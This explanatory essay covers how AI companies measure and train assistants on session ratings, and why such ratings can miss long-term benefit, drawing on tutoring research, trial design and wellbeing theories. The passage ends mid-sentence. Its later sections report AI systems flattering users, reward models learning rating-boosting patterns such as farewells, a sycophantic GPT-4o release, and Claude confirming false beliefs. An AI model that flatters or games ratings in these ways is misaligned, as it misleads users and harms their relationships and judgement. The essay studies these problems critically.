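# Measuring whether an AI system benefits its users over months

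## Session ratings, tutoring systems and controlled trials

The companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude judge and adjust them largely by how people respond in the moment. Whether those people are better off weeks or months later is a separate question and harder to measure. Ines, an imaginary nursing student, consults an assistant three evenings a week from September to December while taking her first statistics course. By the end of term she has left perhaps a dozen thumbs up and one thumbs down.

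The company could learn from those marks which explanations she found clear and which reply annoyed her, but not whether she can pick the right test for a set of patient data without the assistant, or whether she will still manage it on a hospital placement in May. Her exam grade would help only partly, since she might have earned the same grade with the textbook and a study group. Her long-term benefit is the difference between her outcome after weeks or months with the assistant and the outcome she would have had without it, or with another version of it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so measuring the benefit requires experiments as well as better questionnaires.

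### How companies collect ratings and train on them

A session rating is a user's judgement of a reply or conversation, given during the conversation or just after it. The most familiar form is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Google's *Feedback policies* describe a second form, used in AI Studio, the company's site for trying out its models. Two replies appear side by side, and the user votes for one. Google stores the vote with the conversation and details of the model that wrote the replies. A third form is the short survey. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes shows users one that reads "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company treats the answers as a satisfaction metric and cannot train on them.

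Some surveys cover a longer period of use. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked users to rate each assistant they had tried on a five-point scale from "extremely dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied", and found no statistically detectable difference between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Such a rating can reflect a whole term of use, but it is still an opinion about a product. Ines could honestly give an assistant a five without knowing what she would have learned otherwise.

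Most of the time, users don't press any rating button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart, or "Love" reaction. Companies therefore also infer users' opinions from their behaviour. For Meta's social chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, alongside emoji reactions and written feedback. Return visits cover a longer period. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they return to what is useful. This evidence is ambiguous for Ines, who might come back every other evening because she is learning or because she can no longer do the homework alone.

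A lack of feedback is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a user's opinion of a reply and whether she acts on that opinion as separate variables, since a person can like an answer and close the window without reacting to it. Han and colleagues labeled every reply without a heart as zero, which grouped pleased users who didn't react with displeased ones.

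Ratings become behaviour through a training procedure whose usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts from people's choices between replies to the same prompt. Those people need not be users: as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out, the judgements of data annotators supply the "human preferences" that guide training. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. Nie and colleagues use a standard form, in which the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

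1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit people's choices. Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the chance of a heart directly, without using pairs.

In the last step, the assistant writes replies to many prompts and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then alters the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Developers usually blend several scores. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added predicted hearts at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At the highest weight, users left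 28% more hearts in a live test. The replies also became more cheerful, and the share containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users tend to put hearts on farewells, and the reward model had learned this pattern. OpenAI used thumbs data in the rewards for an April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views with or without good reason.

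The procedure favours signals that arrive quickly. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model whose developers turn user interactions into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. At that rate, a developer could complete about 500 cycles in a fifteen-week term before Ines sits her exam.

### Tutoring software and the need for later tests

Education researchers faced a version of this problem decades ago. An intelligent tutoring system is software that follows a learner's steps, estimates what the learner knows, and chooses hints and problems accordingly. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* uses physics homework to illustrate how such systems differ from simpler programs. A student using WebAssign works on paper and types in a final answer, which the program marks right or wrong, and it may give a hint. Andes, an intelligent tutoring system, colours each equation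 green or red as the student enters it and offers help with what is wrong or what to do next.

To respond like this the software needs a stock of correct steps and common mistakes to compare with the student's own. Experts have to be able to solve the task in advance, which limits what such a system can teach. The education researcher Kurt VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, gave the example of two essays. A tutoring system can check an essay on why the sky is blue, because experts can foresee what a good answer must mention. With an essay on why the blues are popular it could help only with the mechanics of writing. (A language model will happily discuss either.)

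Alkhatlan and Kalita (2018), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe two loops. The inner loop handles steps within a problem, and the outer loop picks the next problem from an estimate of what the student has mastered. One popular way of making that estimate, knowledge tracing, keeps a probability for every skill. It needs four numbers per skill: the chance that the student knew it at the start, the chance of learning it at each attempt, the chance of a slip despite knowing it, and the chance of a lucky guess. Say the software puts the chance that a student can draw a force diagram at 40%, with slips at 10% and guesses at 20%. A correct step raises the estimate to

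(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%,

and a little more once the software allows for learning from the attempt itself. When the figure is high enough, the student moves on.

The inference fails if the student got the step right only because a hint had all but given it away. Any tutor is hard to judge by what happens during tutoring, because help improves a student's performance at the time whether or not she learns from it. Human tutors face the same problem. Novice tutors sometimes prompt too much, and VanLehn notes in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that this reduces both errors and learning. Tutors also can't rely on asking students whether they understand. In a 1989 study that VanLehn describes, 85% of the weaker learners' remarks about their own understanding were positive, compared with 54% for the learners who gained most. To find out what a student had learned, researchers therefore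 needed to test her without the system after she had practised with it, and preferably again some time later.

VanLehn's 2011 review averaged the results of experiments that compared several kinds of tutoring with instruction in the same content without a tutor. Human tutors raised results by 0.79 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Step-based systems, which give hints and feedback on each step, raised them by 0.76 SD, and programs that respond only to final answers raised them by 0.31 SD. The near-tie between human tutors and step-based systems was a surprise because many people had thought that human tutors raised results by 2.0 SD, a figure that goes back to a 1984 essay by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, and that intelligent tutoring systems raised them by 1.0 SD.

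The studies behind these averages date from 1975 to 2010, so the averages are not a forecast for an assistant built on a language model. In VanLehn's table of results, the human figure rests on 10 comparisons and the step-based figure on 28. Systems that discuss the reasoning behind each step averaged only 0.40 against no tutoring. Yet in 11 direct comparisons with step-based systems they came out slightly ahead, by 0.16, although none of the 11 differences was statistically reliable. Ranking these averages can mislead, because each comes from studies with different students and different comparison conditions. Later reviews also found gains from tutoring systems, though the size of the gains depended on the kind of test. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, which ran for nine weeks in biology.

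### How a controlled trial works

If Ines's university wanted to know what the assistant does for its statistics students, it could use random assignment. It would recruit 400 willing students and have a computer pick 200 of them at random to get the assistant for the term. The other 200 would be the comparison group, which does not get the system, or gets another version, and shows what would have happened anyway. Because only chance sorted the students, the two groups should be alike on average in ability, motivation and traits that nobody thought to measure. If students chose for themselves whether to use the assistant, the groups might differ from the start, because the keenest students or those already struggling might be more likely to sign up. With random assignment, the difference between the two groups' exam results estimates the average long-term benefit, but not how much Ines herself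 gained.

Suppose the comparison group averages 70 points on an exam with an SD of 10, so that about two thirds of its students score between 60 and 80, and the assistant group averages 72. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the SD, or (72 − 70) / 10 = 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of this size moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The two groups' scores overlap almost completely, and a random student from the assistant group outscores a random student from the comparison group only about 56% of the time. VanLehn's 0.76 SD would be 7.6 points on the same exam, enough to move a student from the middle to the 78th percentile. An effect of 0.2 SD could well matter for a product with millions of users, but Ines could not notice it from her own experience.

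A different 400 students would have produced a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true difference. With 200 students in each group, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1 point. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.04 to 3.96 points, so it just excludes zero. With 50 students in each group, the same two-point gap gives an interval from −1.9 to 5.9 points, which is compatible with either some harm or a large gain.

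AI companies routinely use random assignment in A/B tests. Nie and colleagues typically gave a new model to 10% of traffic, kept the current one for another 10%, and compared engagement over seven days. In some of their small tests before launch, the confidence intervals included zero. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports a thirty-day test with user retention as an outcome. OpenAI's account of its small-scale tests lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company wrote in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. To answer a question like Ines's, A/B tests would mainly need to run longer and measure a different outcome.

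A large number of prompts can make an estimate look more precise than it is. With a million prompts for each version, Han and colleagues estimated the extra hearts at the 0.1 weight as 0.0097 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0007 to 0.0187. This interval is probably too narrow, because they assigned users at random but calculated it as if every prompt were independent, and a single affectionate user can leave many hearts. An analysis by person might well give an interval that includes zero.

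Preregistration guards against a different error, which arises when researchers can choose which results to emphasize after seeing them. A term-long trial produces many outcomes, including exam marks, homework marks, hours of study and confidence ratings. If the assistant had no effect and the team tested ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). To preregister a trial, researchers deposit a dated plan before they see the data. The plan specifies the main outcome, when it will be measured, the number of participants and the analysis, including how to handle dropouts. Readers can then distinguish planned tests from patterns noticed afterwards. The team can still explore the other nine outcomes, as long as it reports them as exploratory.

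## What it means for an AI system to benefit its user

A team that preregisters a trial has to write down its main outcome, and "benefit" is too vague a word to put there. As a formula, a user's long-term benefit is a subtraction:

benefit = outcome with the system − outcome under the comparison.

A claim that an AI system benefits its users is incomplete unless it names the outcome, the comparison, the time span and the users. Changing any of these can change the finding from benefit to harm. The outcome and the comparison are measured on the same scale and at the same date.

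### A gain of 5 points and a benefit of minus 1

Suppose Ines's university tests its statistics students in September and again, with an equally hard test, in December. Students with the assistant go from 60 points to 65. A company could truthfully announce that its users improved by 5 points. But the comparison group, which had the same lectures and homework, went from 60 to 66. The benefit is 5 − 6 = −1 point. The assistant's users learned a good deal over the term and would have learned slightly more without it. (With 200 students in each group a one-point gap could easily be chance, but take the figures as exact for now.)

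The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. If students who had neither the assistant nor a study group improved by only 3 points, the assistant's benefit relative to studying alone is 2 points. Both figures can be correct, and the university should care more about the one based on the alternative its students would actually have. For many people that alternative is now a rival product. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so a comparison with no AI may describe a situation few users would be in. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to compare those versions with each other.

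The figure of −1 also applies only to December, and a test in May could show a wider gap or a reversed one. Because the figure is an average, it would be −1 even if half the students gained 4 points from the assistant and the other half lost 6. In that case, the university would do better to identify the students who gained than to ban the assistant.

### Three accounts of what is good for a person

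Choosing the outcome is harder because it requires a view of what makes a person better off. Philosophers usually group these views into three types.

According to hedonism, a life goes well for someone to the extent that it feels good. The natural measure is mood, which researchers can sample by messaging people at a few random times each day to ask how they feel. A user's enjoyment of a particular reply is weak evidence of how good their life feels. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite psychological research showing that people get used to improvements, so a lift in mood may not last. The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged hedonism itself by imagining a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

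Desire satisfaction theories hold that wellbeing consists of getting what you want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have wellbeing, quotes a 1999 judgement that this was probably the dominant view among economists, social scientists and philosophers. A researcher who accepts this view would ask Ines in September what she wants from the term, then check in December whether she got it and whether she regrets how she went about it. A thumbs up also records a satisfied desire, but only the desire for a good reply to one message.

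Objective list theories name things that make a life better even for someone who is indifferent to them. Knowledge, health and friendship are common entries. An evaluation based on these theories would use tests taken without the AI's help, medical measurements and questions such as how many people Ines could phone in a crisis. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on research into flourishing that covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. One difficulty is that somebody has to write the list and decide how much each entry counts. Desire theorists can set the weights more easily, by how much the person wants each thing.

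Anderson and colleagues decline to choose among these theories. They propose outcomes such as less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. The first two fit a desire theory best, and the others could belong on an objective list. They reject the assumption that a pleasant conversation is a good one. They point out that a woman in labour can be in great pain and very happy, and that an athlete may be proud of a session that hurt. An evening of statistics that leaves Ines frustrated might therefore be one of her more useful ones.

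The accounts will often agree for Ines. If she learns to pick the right test, she will probably be pleased, and she will have both what she wanted and a skill.

### Wanting something now and endorsing it later

People often want things in the moment that they would not choose on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill, so the host can't tell from a nearly empty bowl alone whether to refill it.

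Their model applies this to a platform that offers a stream of posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", which reacts to the current item, and a deliberate side, "system 2", which plans ahead. After each item, the user's deliberate interest continues with probability q. While it lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. Once that interest has run out, the user would rather leave. But with probability p each item appeals to system 1, and the user carries on to the next one anyway, losing W. The authors call p the content's moreishness. For a user who visits at all,

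expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, and there is no moreishness, the average session lasts 5 items and is worth 2.5 to the user. Suppose the company changes its content and the average session lengthens to 6 items. A session is then worth 3 if the content holds the user's deliberate interest for longer (q = 5/6), but 1.5 if it is only more moreish (p = 0.5). The company's data on session length are the same in both cases.

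If the company keeps increasing only moreishness, sessions will grow to 7.5 items, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. If it goes further, the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero value. Some moreishness can still be good for users if the content that tempts them is also better. Suppose v rises by 0.8 times p. The value to the user then peaks at 3.5, with sessions of 6 items, and falls to zero when sessions reach their maximum length of about 11 items.

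The company in this model wants only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do. The model gives some support to counting return visits, as OpenAI does, because in the model system 2 controls the decision to visit, so a user comes only when she expects to gain. But a count of visits cannot measure how much she gains, and real people also open apps out of habit.

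The model fits chat assistants less well than feeds, because a feed supplies the next item automatically, while a chat user normally has to type something. It also leaves out any effect of past use on later needs, so it cannot represent a skill that fades over a term. Finally, it rests on the assumption that the user's deliberate preferences are the real ones. That seems reasonable for potato chips, but it is a philosophical choice that no session data could confirm.

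Researchers who accept the user's own judgment of benefit still have to decide when to ask for it. In September Ines can say that she wants to run an analysis on her own by Christmas, and in December she can say whether she is glad she used the assistant as she did. Her December answer draws on more experience, but the assistant may have influenced it. For example, a student who never learned the material might decide that it didn't matter. Her September answer is free of that influence but may rest on a poor idea of what nursing requires. Asking at both times takes little extra work and at least shows researchers where her answers disagree.

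### An essay, a lonely man and a faster worker

An engineering student taking a compulsory history module asks an assistant for a finished essay and has no wish to learn how to write one. He feels relieved and gets what he wanted, so he benefits on the first two accounts. On an objective-list account, he loses some practice in building an argument (whether that matters if the tool is always available is a question for a later section). After thinking about it for an hour, he might still prefer to spend the weekend on his bridge design, and a desire theorist would then have no grounds for calling him worse off. But if he had also said he hoped to become a journalist, the essay would satisfy one of his desires at the expense of another.

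A widower talks to an assistant every night and feels better each time. If he were asked about his mood right after each conversation, his answers would show an improvement every night for months, while his average mood across the week might barely change. Whether the assistant benefits him also depends largely on what he would have done otherwise. The comfort may simply be good for him if he would have sat alone, but if he would have phoned his sister, he may be losing touch with her. An objective list theorist would count the lost contact as a harm in itself. A hedonist who followed him for longer might also conclude that it harms him, since he may feel worse next winter with fewer people around him.

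The third person, an insurance worker, finishes her reports in four hours instead of six, and after three months she has less confidence in her own ability. The lost confidence is unpleasant, which counts against the assistant on a hedonist view. If she can go home early, the saved time gives her what she wanted, but if her employer fills it with more reports, most of the benefit may go to the employer. If she used to overrate her ability, her lower confidence is more accurate, which Anderson and colleagues would count as an improvement. But if her skill is unchanged and she has merely stopped trusting it, she has lost something. Her employer could find out which by testing her without the assistant, but not by asking how confident she feels.

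### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who measures benefit by a standard that conflicts with a user's stated wishes can be asked what entitles them to judge that user's life. If a researcher concludes from a writing test that the engineering student is worse off, but he says he is happy with the trade-off, he could fairly ask her this. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to build AI that promotes flourishing, but they warn that such systems could contain hidden value judgements and push users towards a narrow set of values while presenting this as benevolence. OpenAI raised a related concern in March 2026 when explaining why it has its models follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own initiative. It said the company would otherwise be adjudicating morality at a very broad level.

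The objection is weaker against measurement than against training, because testing a student's writing takes nothing away from him. But companies turn what they measure into training rewards, and a company that rewarded an assistant for its users' later test scores could end up with an assistant that refuses to write the student's essay.

One reply is to let users choose the outcomes. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly want users to be free to choose either a system that simply follows instructions or one that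 holds them to their longer-term goals.

A trial can use the same idea by asking each participant to name a goal before random assignment, so that the assistant cannot influence the choice. If 55 of 100 people with the assistant reach their goals, compared with 48 of 100 without it, the benefit is 7 percentage points. Some goals will be harder than others, but random assignment should spread the hard ones roughly evenly between the groups. It is less clear how to handle goals that people choose carelessly. Someone who takes ten seconds to name "finish essays faster" may be expressing the kind of momentary preference that the researchers hoped to avoid measuring.

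Another reply is to report several outcomes without adding them up. Suppose an assistant raises the insurance worker's group by 0.3 SD on speed and lowers it by 0.2 SD on confidence. The sum is +0.1 with equal weights, but −0.1 if confidence counts double. Researchers cannot determine from the data which weights are right, and Ziems and colleagues make the general point that the best path for developers depends on whom they ask and how they define benefit. Separate figures let readers apply their own weights. A study can collect several measures even within one domain, as Anthropic's user study does with four for wellbeing. However, a company deciding whether to release a new version still has to weigh speed against confidence, and may do so privately.

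### What developers aim for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic trains them on it. It lists what Claude should attend to when helping someone: the person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, including long-term flourishing. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but the case changes if they have said they want to improve. By this test, Ines and the engineering student should get different replies even if they send the same request. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude is meant to provide it while encouraging the person to find other sources of support, which is close to an objective list view of the widower's case.

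OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version in October 2026 based on five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On that reading, an assistant that leaves Ines unable to choose a test has failed her, even if its answers were good.

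The new text also addresses conflicts between what a user wants in the moment and what she would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI rejects both optimizing for immediate approval and having the model privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about her later view as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email does seem easier than the history essay, where the student may have thought it over and still want the essay.

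In August 2025, OpenAI gave a more concrete account of what it optimizes ChatGPT for. It said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that for a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the user think rather than give her an answer. OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', because people ChatGPT helps will keep subscribing. Anderson and colleagues are more doubtful about such incentives, because usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when a person would be better off using the product less.

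Neither company claims that its models already meet these aims. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. To find out how close the models come, researchers would need more specific claims than these aims. "Having done what you came for" specifies an outcome but no comparison, and the history student would meet that standard on the night he handed in his essay. Anthropic hopes people will feel that Claude has had a positive impact on their lives, but to judge that they would have to compare their lives with how they would have gone without Claude, which they have never observed. A trial could test the narrower claim that first-year nursing students who say in September that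 they want to learn statistics, and who then use Claude for a term, score higher on an unassisted test in May than similar students with a textbook and a study group.

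## Why a well-rated conversation can leave the user no better off

A trial that follows nursing students from September to May takes most of a year, while a thumbs up arrives within seconds. A company would save a great deal of time and money if the thumbs were a good enough guide to the exam. The argument that they aren't has three premises:

1. A session rating records how an exchange seemed to the user at the time.
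2. An exchange can seem good and still do nothing for the user later, or do harm.
3. Training on ratings strengthens whatever raises them, including qualities that don't help.

If all three premises hold, an assistant's ratings could rise from version to version while its users gained nothing more from it. The premises don't show how often this happens, which depends on how far ratings diverge from later outcomes and how much weight developers give to ratings in training.

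### Lectures that feel like learning

Universities met the problem first, in student evaluations of teaching. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory college physics. Experienced, highly rated instructors lectured in the passive classes, while students in the active classes worked in groups and then got feedback from the instructor. The researchers assigned students at random, used the same content and handouts for both groups, and did not promote either method. Each student took one class of each kind, according to Meristem's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*.

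Students scored higher on a test after the active class but felt they had learned more from the lecture. The researchers think students took the extra effort of the active class as a sign that they were learning badly. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report that students listening to a star lecturer feel they are learning, but won't remember the material an hour later. An assistant that gives Ines a clean worked answer may likewise make her feel she is learning more than she is. If it made her choose the statistical test herself and defend the choice, she might learn more but rate the session lower.

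Other students have judged their learning better. In a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt that they had learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school behind them may be better at assessing their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues also expect physics students to discover the value of active classes over a semester, so Ines's ratings in December may be worth more than her ratings in September. But a whole course doesn't always close the gap in perceptions. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in active classrooms felt they had learned a great deal in the course, compared with 77% in lecture-based ones. (Those percentages alone can't tell us which group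 had in fact learned more.)

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to professors at random and made them take a set sequence of follow-on courses. The data cover more than 10,000 students, according to Orzel's *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*. Professors with good student evaluations tended to get good results in their own courses, but the evaluations were a poor predictor of how the same students did in later courses. Students whose professors got the best results in the introductory course did slightly worse later. In mathematics and science, students of the more experienced and senior professors did worse at first and better afterwards.

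Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that evaluations seem to be "completely uncorrelated with actual learning". The academy's records suggest instead that evaluations did track learning as measured by the course's own results, but that those results were a poor guide to how students did later. One possible explanation is that some professors taught closely to the exam and neglected what students would need a year later. Whatever the reason, a company that replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a quiz at the end of the week could still pick the wrong version of an assistant.

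### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice about a quarrel isn't tested by a later exam, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for longer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on such advice, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chat model for eight rounds.

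People who got the affirming replies rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality than the others rated theirs, and were more inclined to come back with similar questions. But they were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. In the live chats, the sycophantic model raised people's belief in their own rightness by about 1 point on a 7-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. Cheng and colleagues also found that about 50% of participants who had read sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault in messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of the others.

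Users seem to have trouble spotting this kind of flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants were as likely to call the sycophantic AI objective as the non-sycophantic one. Models rarely tell people outright that they are right. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, the model called the behaviour unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

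These experiments show that a reply can earn a higher rating and also make people less willing to mend a quarrel. They don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered, because the researchers measured intentions right after the session. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. According to an earlier version of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic model in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference could come from the scolding. They did not include a neutral model because people often read neutral replies as approval. The conflicts that participants recalled were also meant to be ambiguous, so some who felt readier to apologize may have had little to apologize for.

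### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one, and followed people for longer. Its five preregistered studies had 3,075 participants, and all the AI systems were GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. For the neutral version, a second pass removed any remaining validation from each reply. Two of the studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

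They first asked 228 people what they would want from someone close to them or from an AI when discussing a personal problem. Participants wanted emotional support (a difference of 0.77 SD) and recognition of their strengths (0.64 SD) much more from the person. They also wanted certainty about what to do more from the person (0.29 SD), but had no clear preference between the two for practical information.

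Another 391 people then discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version got higher ratings for emotional support (0.54 SD), recognition (0.73 SD) and certainty (0.39 SD), but about the same rating for practical information. It gave users more of the sort of support that people mostly look for from friends and family.

In the next study, 592 people discussed a problem with an AI and then imagined raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD). On this evidence, the widower from the previous section might be a little less likely to phone his sister after a comforting chat. But these were expectations, and nobody checked whether the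 conversations took place.

The three-week trial assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations, choosing from 16 topics. The researchers picked situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval could do the most damage there.

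Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic version more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier chats. A company choosing between the two on session ratings would have picked the sycophantic version.

Despite those ratings, its users were no more intellectually humble than people who had the neutral version (a difference of 0.01 SD) and felt no better understood by other people (−0.08 SD, which could easily be chance). Their emotional wellbeing did not differ either. They spent as much time with others as the neutral group did but found it less satisfying, rating their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends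 and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the AI raised the standard by which people judged each other. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this difference statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers assigned which AI people used, not how understood they felt, so something else could have caused both changes.

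The lower satisfaction is the trial's clearest sign of harm, but it is fairly weak evidence. The team had preregistered the measure as exploratory, and of the trial's four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice over human advice showed a statistically significant effect. The satisfaction gap was also small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade after the third week. Because the gap is between two versions of an AI, it doesn't show whether using either one is better or worse than using no AI.

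The evidence that users were no better off is stronger, though not conclusive. With roughly 340 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.15 SD on either side of an estimate, so the trial can rule out a large gain in humility from the sycophantic version, but not a very small one.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran another preregistered study, of 1,099 people, that helps to interpret the experiments on quarrels. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, participants blamed the other party no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than after one with the neutral version. Blame is not the same as unwillingness to apologize, but the result makes it more likely that the disapproving model caused a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

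In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Developers train reward models on similar votes, which record which reply a person preferred but not the reason.

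### Ratings of harmful conversations with Claude

In the live chats about quarrels and in the three-week trial, the researchers had told a model to take the user's side. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations from ordinary use of Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's story of persecution, or writing a complete message to a partner that the user sends unchanged.

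Anthropic classified 1.5 million conversations and found that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. It studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

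Ratings were lower for some kinds of harm when the text suggested that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs up was well below average where users seemed to have adopted a judgement or taken an action that wasn't their own. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings.

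The comparison has several weaknesses. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and people looking for validation may rate any reply generously. Sharma and colleagues also could not know how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The low ratings from people with regrets are partly a result of the method, because the classifier relied on expressions of regret to detect the harm. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because those users did not know Claude had misled them and so could not mark it down for that.

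### What training does to the difference

Suppose a reply's rating is the sum of two independent qualities, how much it helps and how pleasant it is, and that both follow bell curves. Pleasantness varies twice as much from reply to reply, with an SD of 2 points against 1 point for help. If a developer selects replies for their ratings, the share of the increase that comes from help is

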